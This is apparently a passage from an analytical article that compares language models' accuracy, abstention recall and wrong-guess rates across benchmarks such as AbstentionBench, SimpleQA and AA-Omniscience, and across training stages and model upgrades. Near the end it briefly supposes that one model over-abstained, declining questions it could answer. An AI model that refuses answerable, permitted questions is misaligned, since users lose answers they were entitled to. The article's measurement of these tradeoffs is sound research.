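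| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points while accuracy rose by 3 and 5. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where such training helps most. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level on one set of faulty mathematics problems and got worse on another.

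The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but not in their final answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well, it found more abstentions, though more of them were unjustified. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. So at least part of the ability to abstain seems to survive reasoning training.

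The set-up may exaggerate the decline. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:", a cue to give a definite answer.

Reasoning models don't always abstain less. OpenAI's o1 combined 80% accuracy with 66% recall, about the same recall as several models that don't reason at length. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer SimpleQA's short factual questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did, and suggests that the extra thinking may help them recognize what they don't know. Training that gives no credit for abstaining is a more likely cause of reduced abstention than reasoning is. In the TruthRL experiments, models trained for accuracy alone attempted nearly every question.

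### The stages of Tülu

The Tülu 3 models come closest to a controlled test. Their developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training, along with much of the data. Each stage started from the previous copy, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks that a program can check.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested every stage at two sizes. The changes in brackets are from the previous stage.

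| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% (+23) | 43% (−1) | 70% (+20) | 57% (+8) |
| Preference training | 74% (+9) | 53% (+10) | 79% (+9) | 67% (+10) |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% (+1) | 51% (−2) | 79% (0) | 66% (−1) |

Preference training improved both accuracy and abstention by about the same amount at both model sizes, so a model can become more accurate without abstaining less. Kirichenko and colleagues highlight the decline in abstention after reinforcement learning, which led them to study reasoning models. That decline is a weak result because it is only one or two points, they sampled responses partly at random, the judge makes mistakes, and accuracy hardly changed either. The losses in the reasoning models are more than ten times as large.

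Supervised fine-tuning raised recall on most kinds of unanswerable question but sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. The data did include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, so Tülu had some abstention training. AbstentionBench takes some of its test questions from the same collection, and part of Tülu's improvement may come from training on similar examples.

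Meta's own chat models start from the same base models as Tülu, which allows another comparison. At 8B, Meta's model has higher recall than the finished Tülu (66% against 51%) but lower accuracy (70% against 75%). At 70B, Tülu is ahead on both, with 66% recall and 79% accuracy against 64% and 74%. The two training recipes differ in too many ways to identify the cause of these differences.

None of the training stages had abstention as its main purpose, so these results mostly show how ordinary training affects abstention and provide much less evidence about the effect of abstention training on general capabilities.

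### Two small OpenAI models

In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA in an article on Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The newer model gives 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones.

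Filtering alone could explain the difference only if the filter were extremely good. At GPT-5-thinking-mini's coverage of 48%, a perfect filter on o4-mini's answers would reach 50% accuracy. To match GPT-5-thinking-mini, 96% of the answers the filter withheld would need to be wrong, compared with 76% if it chose at random. It seems more likely that the newer model can also answer some questions correctly that o4-mini can't. Forcing both models to answer every question would help to settle this, but it wouldn't show which part of GPT-5-thinking-mini's training was responsible.

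The improvement also started from a low base. GPT-5-thinking-mini is still wrong more often than it is right.

### Current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs its AA-Omniscience test on most new releases. In October 2026, it introduced v1.1 of the test, after removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones, and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

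Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" with an unusual denominator: it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong, and declines the other 20%, would have a rate of 50%. "Guess rate" is a clearer name, because the figure measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly.

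The guess rates below correspond to much smaller shares of all questions. The figures come from Artificial Analysis, including its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where the company gives only some of a model's figures, the rest are calculated from the model's accuracy, guess rate or net score (right minus wrong).

| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
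|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, although both Claude models get more questions right. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives 10 more right answers than Carbon but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

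A filter might close that gap. Fable 5.1 answers 90 of every 100 questions, and the filter would have to withhold 27 of those answers to match Carbon's results. About 17 of the 27, or 64%, would have to be wrong, whereas only 24% would be wrong if the filter chose at random. These scores alone can't show whether a filter could pick out wrong answers that well.

A model can abstain often and still have strong general capabilities, as Carbon does. At its release in October 2026, Carbon had the top score on the company's Intelligence Index, with 59 points to 58 for Opus 5.5. The index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. With its maker's coding tool, Carbon came within three points of the leader on a separate index for coding agents. It also led on a test of scientific research tasks, but several other models scored higher at producing business documents.

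AA-Omniscience is part of the Intelligence Index, so the comparison is slightly circular. Accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index, and avoiding wrong guesses has a weight of 5%. If the second component is 100 minus the guess rate, it gives Carbon about two more points than Opus 5.5. With AA-Omniscience removed and the rest rescaled, both models score about 57.5, so Carbon loses its one-point lead but still matches one of the strongest models of the time.

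Argon, which abstains even more, scored 50 on this index, seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month earlier, the two models had tied at 53 on the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Whether the most cautious of these models matched its rivals in general capability thus depended on which tests Artificial Analysis included.

Judging by the available figures, the models that have since overtaken Carbon don't share its caution. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's factual accuracy is second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). If Astra's accuracy is between 65% and 70%, for example, 18–21% of its responses are wrong.

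A model doesn't need much capability to have a low guess rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the older version of the test was 1%, which Artificial Analysis measured in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

Net scores have nonetheless risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Carbon has since scored 54 on a version of the benchmark that the company says lowers most models' scores.

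### Why upgrades don't isolate abstention training

Comparing a model with its predecessor at least keeps the developer the same. The next table gives guess rates before and after five upgrades, with each pair tested on the same version of AA-Omniscience.

| Upgrade | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 50% |
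| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 50% | 59% |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Four of the five newer models guess more than the ones they replaced. General capability rose sharply when Google's guess rate fell steeply and also when OpenAI's rose, so progress requires neither a lower guess rate nor a higher one.

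A model can also guess more often and still be better on factual questions. Opus 5's net score was 7 points above Opus 4.8's. For Fable 5.1, an equal rise in wrong answers canceled out the gain in correct ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the guess rates imply that wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions.

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Argon looks most like the effect of abstention training. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly, which together with its guess rate implies that about 39% of its responses were wrong. Argon got 50% right and 7.5% wrong. Filtering out some of the older model's answers could account for this change on its own. If a perfect filter had cut Gemini 3 Pro's answers to the number Argon attempted, 97% of those left would have been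 correct, compared with 87% of Argon's.

Over roughly the same period, Google's score on the Intelligence Index rose by 23 points, from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 53 for Argon. If Google did train Argon to abstain, the training didn't prevent a large general improvement. It could still have lowered Argon's score, for example from 55 to 53, but nobody outside Google can test a version without that training.

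GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it more often left out key facts. Learning to say only what it is sure of could make a model do this, but Sol's guess rate of 55% gives little sign that it is especially cautious, so the omissions may have another cause.

Released products can also contain more than one model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, including 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, so its score reflects both models. Testers also have to decide how to count safety refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one including the fallback answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

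The guess rate also depends on the choice of questions. Argon's was 15% on the old version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on the new one, with no new training in between, while its accuracy changed by only two points. GPT-6 Astra's guess rate only fell from 51% to 50%, so the new questions didn't make every model more cautious. Perhaps many of Argon's few errors had been on ambiguous or faulty questions that the company then fixed.

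Carbon gives about 12 more answers per 100 questions than Argon, a net increase of 10 right answers and 2 or 3 wrong ones. Carbon may have more knowledge, or Argon may have been able to answer many of those questions correctly but declined them, in which case Google mostly corrected over-abstention. A forced-answer test of Argon on the questions it declines would help distinguish these explanations.
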